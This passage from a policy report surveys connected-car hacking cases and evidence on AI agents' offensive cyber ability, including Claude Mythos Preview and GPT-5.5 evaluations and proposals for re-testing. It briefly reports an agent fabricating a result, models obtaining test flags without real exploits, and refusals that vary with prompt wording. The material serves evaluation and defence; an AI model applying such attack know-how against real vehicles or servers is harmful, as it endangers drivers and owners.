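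The number of cars that share a flaw can also be a poor guide to how quickly an attacker could compromise them. In 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego published work on alarm systems that dealers fit to cars before selling them. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* says that thieves could unlock at least 2.2 million cars through a Bluetooth connection. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, found that installers had connected the vulnerable units to sensitive wiring, including the ignition and the CAN bus, and that some owners might not know they had one. Bluetooth has a short range, so a thief has to go to each car, whereas the Kia attack could be carried out from anywhere. At 30 seconds per car, a program working through a list of number plates could have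 taken control of 2,880 Kias in a day.

| Case | Way in | What an attacker could do | Cars exposed | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Infotainment system, over the mobile network | Interfere with brakes, transmission and, at low speed, steering | 1.4 million recalled | Recall followed publication |
| Kia, 2024 | Dealer website | Locate, unlock, start | Models from 2022 to 2025, and many older ones in part | About nine weeks |
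| Subaru, 2024 | Staff portal | Locate, unlock, start, see a year of movements | Connected cars in three countries | 16 hours |
| Kaspersky audit, 2025 | Contractor's web application | Reportedly shift gears or stop the engine while driving | All connected cars of one maker | — |
| Shah and Curry, US systems, 2026 | Customer login servers | Locate, unlock, start | Any connected car with an account on the servers | About two hours |
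| Shah and Curry, Australian system, 2026 | Credentials left in the phone app | Locate, unlock, start | Any customer with the remote functions enabled | Hours, by one account |
| Dealer-fitted alarms, 2026 | Bluetooth, near the car | Unlock and, on some units, start | At least 2.2 million | About 18 months |

The alarm maker, Acrisure, called the real-world risk low. Malwarebytes' *Millions of cars could be tracked and unlocked* (2026) compares the company with Subaru and notes that Acrisure took about 18 months to release a fix. A company can protect every car that depends on its server by repairing the server once, but a fix for the alarms has to reach millions of separate devices.

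A regulator comparing two capability findings would need to know how dangerous an attacker's control of a car would be and how many cars the attacker could reach at once. A model that can unlock any car of a certain make may threaten more people than one that can disable the brakes of a single car after hours of physical access. But the second model could still cause a death, and a single severity score would not show that difference.

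### The skills behind the attacks

The server attacks mainly required web and app testing. The researchers read code that a website sends to every visitor, watched how an app communicates with its servers, and checked whether those servers enforced their own rules. After finding a way in at Kia, they needed a few hours to understand the relevant functions. Shah and Curry worked for a couple of weeks on the login system behind the Australian attack. Curry thought most of his readers would already know the techniques he used on Subaru, and that the part worth publishing was how much access he gained.

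A developer might test a model for car-hacking ability on a simulated CAN bus and find nothing alarming, even though the same model is good at finding security flaws in websites. That web-hacking skill could expose far more cars than skill at attacking a CAN bus. Tests for risks to connected cars therefore need to include imitation dealer sites, staff portals and login servers, and a jump in a model's general web-hacking scores is a reason to repeat them.

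Attacks on the car itself require other skills. Firmware analysis means working out what a device's software does without the maker's source code, and Miller and Valasek also had to change how a chip behaved. Reverse engineering CAN messages is harder to practise without a vehicle. Makers seldom publish what the messages mean, and the meanings vary between models, so researchers have to infer them from how a real car responds. Miller and Valasek also had to understand why the safety systems rejected some of their commands.

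Moving from the infotainment system to the ECUs combines these skills. A test could give a model separate credit for getting into the infotainment unit, getting messages onto the CAN bus and making an ECU act on them. The simulated car would also need a realistic gateway, because without one a weak model could look dangerous.

Researchers also need cars to test on. Miller and Valasek had a Jeep, Curry had his mother's Subaru, and the Kia group filmed its demonstration with a rented car. A car costs money, but it lets researchers check what a command actually did. During the work on the US login servers, Shah and Curry did not accept a server's reply as proof that a car had carried out a command. They refreshed the car's status after every request and asked the owner to confirm the physical result, according to Cybernews. An evaluator who gives a model credit whenever a server accepts its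 command could record an attack as successful even if the car's doors stayed locked.

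## What AI agents have done on car-hacking tasks

AI agents have done some of the work that car hackers do. The evidence comes from a contest, a few companies and university researchers. It varies in how much the AI did and how closely the target resembled a car on the road, so a five-level scale helps to compare the results. At the first level, a model gives advice and a person does the work. At the second, the model completes one subtask, such as working out what a CAN message means. At the third, it completes several subtasks under human direction. At the fourth, it carries out a full attack on a test bench (a set of car computers wired together in a laboratory). At the fifth, it carries out a full attack on a production car without help.

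A limited search of news reports, the web and research papers found nothing at the two highest levels. The search did not specifically cover car-hacking benchmarks or AI work on the firmware of production cars, so it may have missed a published result.

Early AI hacking systems only gave advice. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes one called PentestGPT, which could reason about an attack but needed people to run its commands and tell it the results. According to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), more recent systems run the tools themselves but still have trouble keeping to a strategy over many steps and deciding when to give up on a line of attack. Both problems matter for cars, where an attacker has to get through several systems in turn.

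### Results on vehicles and vehicle software

The Car Hacking Village has held a contest at the DEF CON security conference since 2015, with targets ranging from single ECUs to actual vehicles. The most ambitious claim comes from AUTOCRYPT (2026), a vehicle security company, which says in a press release that its team beat 83 others there in August 2026. It says the team was the first to complete every challenge and secured first place within the first 25 hours of the 50-hour contest. Several AI agents searched for flaws and possible lines of attack at the same time, while the company's researchers reviewed the findings and decided what to do next.

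The agents seem to have done several subtasks under human direction, but AUTOCRYPT does not name the model in its release or say which challenges the agents helped to solve. The company plans to use the same approach in the services it sells, so it has a commercial reason to give the AI credit. There was no comparison group. The company's researchers are specialists who might have won without AI, and other teams may have used AI too. A regulator would want to know how long the same people would have taken without it.

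Falch, in *AI CAN Bus Reverse Engineering [Claude Code]*, gives more detail about a single subtask, decoding CAN messages. He describes tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by CSS Electronics, which sells equipment for recording CAN traffic. He gave the agent a recording from a Mercedes E350 and asked it to find the signals for the car's speed and engine revolutions. It found both in under five minutes. Falch says an expert working by hand often needs hours for each signal.

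The agent had a good deal of help. The recording included a second set of speed and revolution readings in a standard format as a reference, so the agent could look for values that rose and fell with them. Falch calls this the "sunshine scenario". He had also spent perhaps five to ten hours with Claude preparing instructions and analysis scripts, using signals whose meaning he already knew.

The agent only read a recording, and knowing which message reports a car's speed does not let anyone control the car. To control it, an attacker has to find the messages that the ECUs obey and get them past any gateway. But carmakers protect cars less by keeping their message formats secret if someone without specialist skills can decode signals in minutes.

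Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, tested a system built mainly for defence. They wrote nine pieces of software modelled on real car components, including a gateway and an update program, and planted 47 flaws in them. Using fixed rules alone, the system found 16 of the flaws (34 per cent). With OpenAI's GPT-4o added, it found 33 (about 70 per cent). It raised no false alarms on two clean files, but this was a small check, because the researchers did not count unexpected findings in the nine flawed files as errors.

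The system also has an attack mode, which combines flaws into a plan and writes a script for each step. It returns the scripts as text and never runs them. Finding the flaws was one subtask, and a current model might find more than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But the system could read the source code, which someone attacking a production car seldom has.

Shah and Curry's attack on a carmaker's Australian servers is the only one of these cases in which an AI model helped people take control of production cars. Press accounts disagree about which subtask the model did, so it may have done two.

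Some news reports about AI and cars can be mistaken for evidence of AI car hacking. *ИИ посадили за руль настоящей Corolla. До финиша добралась только GPT-6 Astra* (Antipov, September 2026) reports on a test in which AI models drove a real Toyota Corolla. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the finish, but the models did not have to break into the car. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes researchers who used signs with misleading text to make a driving model turn towards pedestrians. A language model helped them choose the words, but the attack deceived the driving model without breaking into the car's computers.

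### Results on comparable devices

Agents have worked with less help on simpler devices. In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) built two agents on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1. One scans a device and plans the attacks, and the other carries them out and tries a different approach if an attack fails. The main target was IoTGoat, a deliberately vulnerable imitation of a home router that runs as a virtual machine. The agents succeeded in 189 of 200 attempts on IoTGoat and 58 of 60 on a second practice target, or 95 per cent overall. Most of the attacks on IoTGoat took less than a minute on average.

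The 200 attempts on IoTGoat were 20 repetitions of ten attacks. They are good evidence that the agents could repeat those attacks, but not that the agents would succeed on 95 per cent of other devices. The flaws were already known, and the researchers' software looked up public attack scripts for the agents to choose from. In one example, the model's output refers to the IoTGoat challenge by name, so the model may have recognised the target.

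Of the 11 failures on IoTGoat, the model refused in five, did not correct errors in its commands in five, and made up a result in one. Excluding the refusals, the agents succeeded in 189 of 195 attempts, or 97 per cent. The researchers found that the wording of their instructions affected how readily the model refused, so a more persistent user might meet fewer refusals.

The agents carried out these attacks from start to finish without human help, but IoTGoat has no gateway, CAN bus or moving parts. A similar result on a realistic set of car computers would count as a full attack on a test bench.

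Researchers at the security company Claroty found five flaws in a video intercom made by Zenitel after several hours of analysis. They then gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a firmware update for the same intercom and the tools to take the firmware apart. In under ten minutes, the agent wrote a report on numerous flaws, most of which Zenitel had already disclosed and repaired. Claroty says nobody had published the technical details, so the agent had to find the evidence itself.

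The researchers chose the device, gave the agent detailed instructions and directed it to the intercom's web service, which they knew was the most exposed part. They do not report testing its findings on a working intercom or say how many were wrong. This was one subtask, but it is important for cars because attackers also have to analyse the embedded software in telematics and infotainment units.

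| Result | Target | What the AI did | What people did | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOCRYPT | Contest targets, from ECUs to vehicles | Looked for flaws and lines of attack | Reviewed findings and chose the next steps | Several subtasks under human direction, by the company's account |
| Falch | Recorded traffic from a Mercedes | Decoded two signals | Supplied the recording, reference signal and instructions | One subtask |
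| Petrovic and colleagues | Car software with planted flaws | Helped find 33 of 47 flaws and wrote attack scripts | Wrote the software and the rules | One subtask; the attack scripts were advice |
| Australian server attack, 2026 | A carmaker's production servers | Guessed server addresses or studied source code | Chose the target, combined the flaws and tested the result | One or two subtasks |
| Swinea and colleagues | Virtual devices with known flaws | Planned and ran complete attacks | Built the targets and supplied the tools | Full attack, but not on a car |
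| Claroty | Intercom firmware | Found flaws | Chose the device and directed the search | One subtask, but not on a car |

The scale combines how independently the AI worked with how realistic the target was, and no result in the table is high on both. Swinea and colleagues' agents worked alone on an artificial target, while the model in the Australian attack did a small part of an attack on real cars.

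Human researchers have already carried out an attack that would count as the highest level if an AI did it unaided. Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation* reports that the security firm PCA Cyber Security tracked a Volkswagen ID.4, recorded a conversation inside it, and took over functions including the wipers and sunroof. An attacker would have to be within Bluetooth range and get someone to accept a pairing request, so an agent would need to deceive the driver as well as exploit the software.

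### How contest targets differ from production cars

Contest designers usually make sure that each challenge has a solution, so a team that has found nothing after ten hours knows there is still something to find. Someone examining a production ECU may be looking for a flaw that does not exist. Contest organisers also give teams physical access to the hardware, whereas a remote attacker has to buy a similar car or part to practise on, or work without one.

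An agent that succeeds on one car may not succeed on another. In *The Reality Check of AI-Turbocharged Vulnerabilities*, written for the vehicle security company Upstream, Maimon (2026) writes that carmakers may have to support several generations of ECUs, parts whose software belongs to suppliers, and systems that have been in production for 10 to 15 years. An agent that can analyse one supplier's firmware might make no progress with another's or be unable to obtain it. Claroty expects encrypted and unpublished firmware to hold up AI-led research for a while. But CHIP's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) points out that competing carmakers fit the same chips, so a flaw in one chipmaker's firmware can affect hundreds of thousands of cars of different makes.

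Contest targets also make it easier to learn from failure. In many hacking contests, a team proves it has solved a challenge by finding a hidden code, so it knows at once whether it has succeeded. If an attack crashes a virtual machine, someone can restore it in seconds. With a production car, a wrong message might disable an ECU or set off a safety system, and a server may accept a command that the car then ignores.

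Suppose an attack has four stages and an agent succeeds at each one 70 per cent of the time. If the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack in $0.7^4$, or 24 per cent, of runs. If it can try each stage up to three times, its chance of passing a stage rises to $1-0.3^3$, or 97 per cent, and its chance of completing the attack to about 90 per cent. Retrying helps this much only if the agent can tell when a stage has failed and the failure leaves the target intact. Both are usually true of a practice target, but neither is certain on a real car. An agent's success rate on a resettable test bench could therefore be much higher than its success rate on a real car.

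Contests can also understate the danger, because criminals do not have to stop after 50 hours and can pick the easiest car on the market. Some flaws in production systems, such as the default password that gave Shah and Curry access to two carmakers' login servers, are too simple to make good contest challenges.

### Whether general hacking results carry over

Many attacks on cars go through the maker's servers, so results from ordinary hacking tests should be relevant to cars. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 software vulnerabilities that the car industry reported between 2022 and 2024. According to CHIP, the share in apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in ten years. McRae (2026), apparently describing the same study in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, puts that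 share at more than a third. The counts depend partly on where researchers looked, but a third is enough to make web-hacking ability relevant. Shah (2026) points out in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* that a connected car's hardware always communicates with some service that has to be reachable from the internet.

General tests show that agents can break into some servers without special preparation. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports on a study that tested 19 models on 300 controlled servers without telling the models about their particular targets. The success rate reached 69.3 per cent, but according to the article, this is not the rate at which agents would break into real companies.

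Shah's account of the Australian work describes obstacles that such a test may leave out. He and Curry found an administration tool that let them look up customers and add features to cars, but not control the cars remotely. They turned to the carmaker's login system instead, and needed several days just to get past its web defences. An agent that breaks into a test server in a few minutes has not shown that it could recognise a dead end like the administration tool, or keep working towards the same goal for weeks.

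The Kaspersky auditors needed more than web skills to reach a car's driving functions. IT-Online's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) explains that they had to alter the telematics unit's firmware to get from the servers to the CAN bus. A model's web-hacking score is little evidence of whether it could alter firmware in this way.

General hacking results are therefore best at predicting whether a model can locate, unlock or start a car, because the server is already authorized to do those things. Even for these attacks, a low score would not be very reassuring, since some carmakers' mistakes have been simple enough for a weak model to exploit. Evaluators need to test a model on car components to find out whether it can interfere with a car's brakes or engine.

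### What a car-specific test would measure

A capability test for cars would need targets that the model has not seen. Evaluators could build several test benches from different makers' telematics units, gateways and ECUs, connect them to imitation carmaker servers, and regularly replace some of the benches to keep solutions out of training data. They would not have to plant every flaw. At the Pwn2Own Automotive contest in January 2026, teams found 76 unique vulnerabilities in three days, according to SecurityWeek's *Infotainment, EV Charger Exploits Earn Hackers $1M at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026). Planted flaws are still useful because evaluators can tell when a model has missed one. Some targets should have no known flaw, so that evaluators can measure how often the model falsely claims success.

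The evaluators should also decide how much help to allow. They could give the same tasks to specialists working alone, specialists with the model, beginners with the model, and the model alone. Comparing specialists with and without the model would supply the comparison missing from AUTOCRYPT's result. The beginners' results would show whether the model lets people hack cars when they could not do so without it. Evaluators should record every hint, even one as small as Claroty's advice to start with the web service. They should measure the model's ability with its safeguards switched off, then test the released version separately to see how well the safeguards work.

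Evaluators should fix the number of attempts, the time limit and the computing budget in advance. For a given number of runs, they usually learn more about a model's range by testing it on many different targets than by repeating a few attacks. Some runs should last for days, because abilities that depend on the kind of persistence Shah and Curry needed would not show up within an hour.

An attack should count as successful only if an instrument outside the attacked system records a physical effect, such as a lock opening or a motor stopping. The Pwn2Own contest offers a partial model. Its organizer, Zero Day Initiative, recorded a "full win with the add-on" for a team that ran its own code on a car charger and also manipulated the charging signal.

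Pwn2Own also separates new flaws from known ones, labeling an attempt a "collision" if it relies on a flaw that someone had already found, according to VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 3* (2026). A capability test should record that difference but still count known flaws, because a model that can exploit only those is still dangerous to cars that have not been patched.

For safety, the benches should have no connection to the internet or the mobile network, and shielding should block their radio signals. Small motors can stand in for engines and brakes. A person should be able to cut the power at any time, and the test should stop if the agent tries to reach anything outside the bench. Tests on whole cars should come last, with the maker's consent and the car unable to move.

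The evaluators would also need a plan for any real flaws the model finds. According to AutoConnectedCar's *Hackers Win Over $1Million Found Vulnerabilites in EV Chargers* (2026), the Pwn2Own organisers give manufacturers 90 days to release a repair before publishing the technical details. That may be too short for cars, since Volkswagen was still sending out its repairs for the ID.4 after 18 months. Evaluators could give the model's scores to its developer and the regulator immediately. Until the repair for a flaw has reached most of the cars, they could share its details only with the companies that have to fix it.

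## Claude Mythos Preview and the re-testing of hacking ability

The results of a hacking test can go out of date within weeks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models available by the end of January 2026 and reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that these models consistently failed hacking challenges that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and exploit them with no human help after the first instruction. The February result may have been accurate for the models tested, but two months later it no longer described AI in general.

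### What Anthropic found before release

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly a month of testing at Anthropic. The model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when users asked it to. Some of these users, engineers with no formal security training, left the model running overnight and had a complete working exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack a system) by morning.

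The most useful figure for surveillance comes from a test that Anthropic had already run on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The test measured how often the model could turn flaws in Firefox that Mozilla has since fixed into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with the same tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer could therefore make a model better at attacking telematics software without doing any work on security. In this case, Anthropic found the change in its own tests before a general release.

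Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its evidence so that it can later prove it held that evidence at the time. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them.

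Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. None of the eleven partners is a carmaker. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models of this class widely. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this access arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

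The security writer Bruce Schneier gave a less flattering explanation in Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*. He thought the model was too expensive for Anthropic to release generally, and that hinting at hidden powers could raise the company's valuation. Both explanations may be partly true. More importantly for surveillance, he wrote that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, and that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already generally available, to be comparable to Mythos. If so, withholding one model would do little to contain the ability, and models already on the market might have had part of it for some time.

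### How much help Aisle gave its models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that Aisle, the company he founded, cut out the pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed them to small, cheap models. For a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, Aisle also told the models what the code was for and which part of the input came from the network. Each model answered a single request, without tools or any way to run code. All eight models spotted the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

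A flaw in another system, OpenBSD, was much harder. One small model worked out the whole problem, while another described the faulty code as robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often included hints about the kind of error to consider.

After a reader raised the question, Aisle also showed the models the repaired FreeBSD code. They wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs. A repaired function looks very like the faulty one, so the models would probably do better on ordinary code. But even a much lower error rate would be a problem when searching a whole program. If a program has 10,000 functions, only one faulty, and a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones, it raises about 500 false alarms. Anthropic's set-up avoided most false alarms by letting Mythos Preview run the software to check whether suspected flaws were real.

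Fort says the experiment does not show that open models can find and exploit such flaws on their own. He argues that good agent software would narrow the search and give the model the same kind of context. That is reasonable, but it means much of the ability lies in the agent software and the experts who build it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, objects to how much context the models received. In a comment on the essay, Fort replied that these were toy experiments and that the company's record on real software was better evidence.

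Since mid-2025, AISLE's system has found more than 180 flaws in over 30 software projects. The company sells this kind of work, but the projects' maintainers confirmed the flaws. AISLE later claimed to match Mythos Preview at finding zero-days using widely available models, though not at writing exploits.

The experiment shows that several released models had a limited latent capability. They could recognise a serious flaw once somebody had pointed them to the right code, which a test that only asked them to search a whole program might have missed. It does not show that they could have picked that code out of thousands of functions, confirmed the flaw or exploited it. Aisle's record is stronger evidence about finding flaws, but experts built its system around several models, so the record can't show what any single model contributed. Schneier's word "reproduced" therefore overstates the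 evidence, as does The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

Evaluators could settle the matter by putting the same models in good agent software, giving them whole programs without hints, and mixing repaired versions with faulty ones. The experiment suggests that a specialist who already suspects one function in a car's telematics unit could get a useful second opinion for a few cents, while a thief who has a copy of the firmware but no idea where to look would get much less help.

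### The 32-step cyber range

AISI's evidence on GPT-5.5 is stronger because it asked the models to carry out whole attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

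The range is in some ways easier to attack than a real company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. This table shows exact 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from AISI's counts.

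| Model | Attempts that finished the range | Range of plausible true success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |

The newer checkpoint appears to be twice as good as the first, but ten attempts each are too few to establish that. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap this large would arise if both versions had the same true success rate. Between them they finished 9 of 20 attempts. If those nine successes fell at random, the chance that the first version would get three or fewer is

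$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}} \approx 0.185$$

A gap this large in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the probability that two equally good versions would differ by at least this much doubles to about 0.37.

If the success rates stayed at 30 and 60 per cent, the probability would fall to 0.11 with 20 attempts per version and to about 0.01 with 40. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, an evaluator would need between 40 and 50 attempts per version. Anthropic announced a price of $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. At that price, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens could cost $2,500 or more, so 50 attempts might cost $125,000 before any discounts. A large developer could afford that, but a university group might not.

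The equal scores of GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview are also weak evidence, because with ten attempts each, their true success rates could differ by about 35 percentage points in either direction. Other results suggest that the models are close. AISI has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Under a tight budget, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. These results measure ability, and the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 might still block such an attack.

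The newer checkpoint also improved on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. Cooling Tower involves an attack on an industrial control system. As in a car attack, the intruder must get through ordinary computers before reaching machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck among those computers.

Statistical tests of this kind are needed to show that a model's success rate has changed, but not to show that it can do something at all. If a model that failed every earlier test completes an attack once, with a full record of how, that is already a capability finding. A regulator would be wrong to wait for a p-value below 0.05 before treating it as one.

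### How budget and agent software change the score

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have reported that none of them could finish it.

AISI also measures a model's time horizon on shorter hacking tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. On the same tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when it was given 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

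AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustrative example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 5 to 6 points, and the next would require 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds the same pattern on AISI's cyber ranges for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with no sign of levelling off.

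Defensive work seems to need a smaller budget than hacking. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) scored models at different spending limits on contest hacking challenges and on investigations of past attacks. Success at hacking rose steadily with spending, while the best models nearly reached their maximum score on the investigations after about 20 tool calls. Testing a model on a budget that is adequate for a security assistant could therefore badly understate its ability as an attacker.

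Changing the agent software can also turn a score of zero into a success. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) discusses ExploitBench, an academic benchmark built on 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In the benchmark's standard agent software, Mythos Preview took full control of the engine through 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so through any. One other model took full control through two flaws, but only in proprietary agent software, so an evaluator who used only the standard software would have recorded it as unable to do this. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, and the benchmark's creators checked the transcripts.

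With an open-weight model, attackers can make all these changes themselves. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) therefore compares five ways of improving the hacking ability of an agent built on one downloadable model, within a fixed computing budget. A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters could do the same before release, while it can still decide not to publish them.

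### A re-testing procedure

A later test can separate the effects of the model, the budget and the agent software only if evaluators save the exact model version, tasks, instructions, agent software, budget, scoring rules and full logs at release. For car hacking, the tasks include the test benches and imitation carmaker servers, all of which must stay secret.

Frozen tasks eventually become too easy. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum on many of Anthropic's older benchmarks. Evaluators therefore need to reserve some tasks that the model could not solve at release, since those leave the most room to detect improvement.

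In a re-test, evaluators first repeat the original test, then test the same model with the best elicitation now available. If the developer has updated the model, the evaluators also test the new version in both ways.

| Model version | Agent software and budget | Likely reason for a higher score than at release |
|---|---|---|
| As released | As at release | Chance, or a fault in the test |
| As released | Best now available | Latent capability, or new tools |
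| Updated | As at release | A change in the model |
| Updated | Best now available | Any of these, and the closest match to what a skilled attacker has today |

The evaluators should use several budgets, such as 2.5, 10, 50 and 100 million tokens per attempt. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, they should report the rate at that budget as a minimum. AISI's partner Irregular also suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand attempts to find flaws in OpenBSD. The attempt that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be. An attacker should therefore expect to pay closer to the full $20,000, which is 2 cents per car for a flaw that affects a million cars.

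A model can obtain a test's hidden code, called a flag, without carrying out an attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models and found evidence of a real exploit behind only 62 to 87 per cent of the flags, depending on the benchmark. In other cases the flag was exposed, or the model remembered it, guessed it or worked it out by reasoning alone. Counting only the flags with an observed attack lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 per cent and changed their ranking. If evaluators scored the release test by flags and the re-test by logs, the stricter scoring could hide a real improvement.

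*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models below a price limit on ten hacking challenges, each divided into checkpoints so that models could earn partial credit. No agent completed any challenge in preliminary tests, so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero. When scored by checkpoints, the best model got 35 per cent of the way on average.

Before starting, the evaluators should also decide what result would lead to action. Suppose a model fails in all 50 attempts on an imitation carmaker server at release. By the rule of three, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. If it succeeds in 6 of 50 attempts six months later, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, so the rate has probably risen. The evaluators should already have called the developer after the first verified success.

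Re-tests need more than one kind of trigger. Testing on a fixed schedule, such as the three-month interval that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, catches gradual improvements in prompting that nobody announces. An update should also trigger a re-test, even if the developer keeps the model's name, since AISI points out that later versions of the same model can be notably more capable. So should new agent software that clearly improves the hacking scores of similar models, and a sharp fall in prices, which lets more attackers afford the larger budgets. To keep the cost down, evaluators could run a few of the hardest tasks each time and repeat the whole set only if a score changes.

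### How fast the frontier moves

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued, the horizon would grow by a factor of $2^{6/4.7}$, or about 2.4, in six months and $2^{12/4.7}$, or about 5.9, in a year. AISI's November 2025 estimate, a doubling every 8 months, would give factors of only 1.7 and 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump. The estimates for long tasks are also uncertain, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

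These figures compare the best model at one time with the best model some months later, so they do not mean that a model released in April will be 2.4 times as capable in October. An unchanged model's expected score on the same test stays the same, but people can get more out of the model with a larger budget or better agent software. The sixfold rise in one model's horizon, from 40 minutes to 4 hours, came from a larger budget alone and was about as large as the gain from a year of new models at AISI's February rate. Old models therefore need re-testing because budgets and agent software change, while the doubling time indicates how soon a different model may overtake them.

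The doubling time also matters to carmakers because attackers can switch to a newer model while a car waits for a repair. At AISI's February rate, the horizon of the best models would grow about 14-fold in the 18 months that Volkswagen's ID.4 repairs had already taken. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

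### What developers have promised

Developers have put some of these triggers into their safety policies. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of further training and better elicitation had accumulated. The second condition is close to a fixed date. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the six-month rule is better treated as a precedent than a current commitment.

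The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied more on events to trigger re-testing. It covered updates that brought unexpectedly large gains, and major changes in how OpenAI offered an existing model, such as allowing users to fine-tune it. Both conditions depend on OpenAI's own actions, so neither would clearly apply if an outsider wrote agent software that made a two-year-old model much better at hacking.

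The highest cyber rating OpenAI has given any of its models has since risen from High to Critical, the top level in that framework. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at Critical. Because the two ratings concern different models, the change shows how far OpenAI's best model had advanced in seven months, but not whether GPT-5.3-Codex deserved a higher rating. To find that out, OpenAI would have to test the older model again with September's agent software and budgets.

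The two levels may also fit connected cars poorly. The 2025 framework defined them largely by attacks on well-defended systems, and to reach Critical, a model had to be able to develop zero-day exploits for many such systems without human help. A model that could only try default passwords, as Shah and Curry did on carmakers' login servers, might reach neither level.

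## How developers detect harmful use of released models

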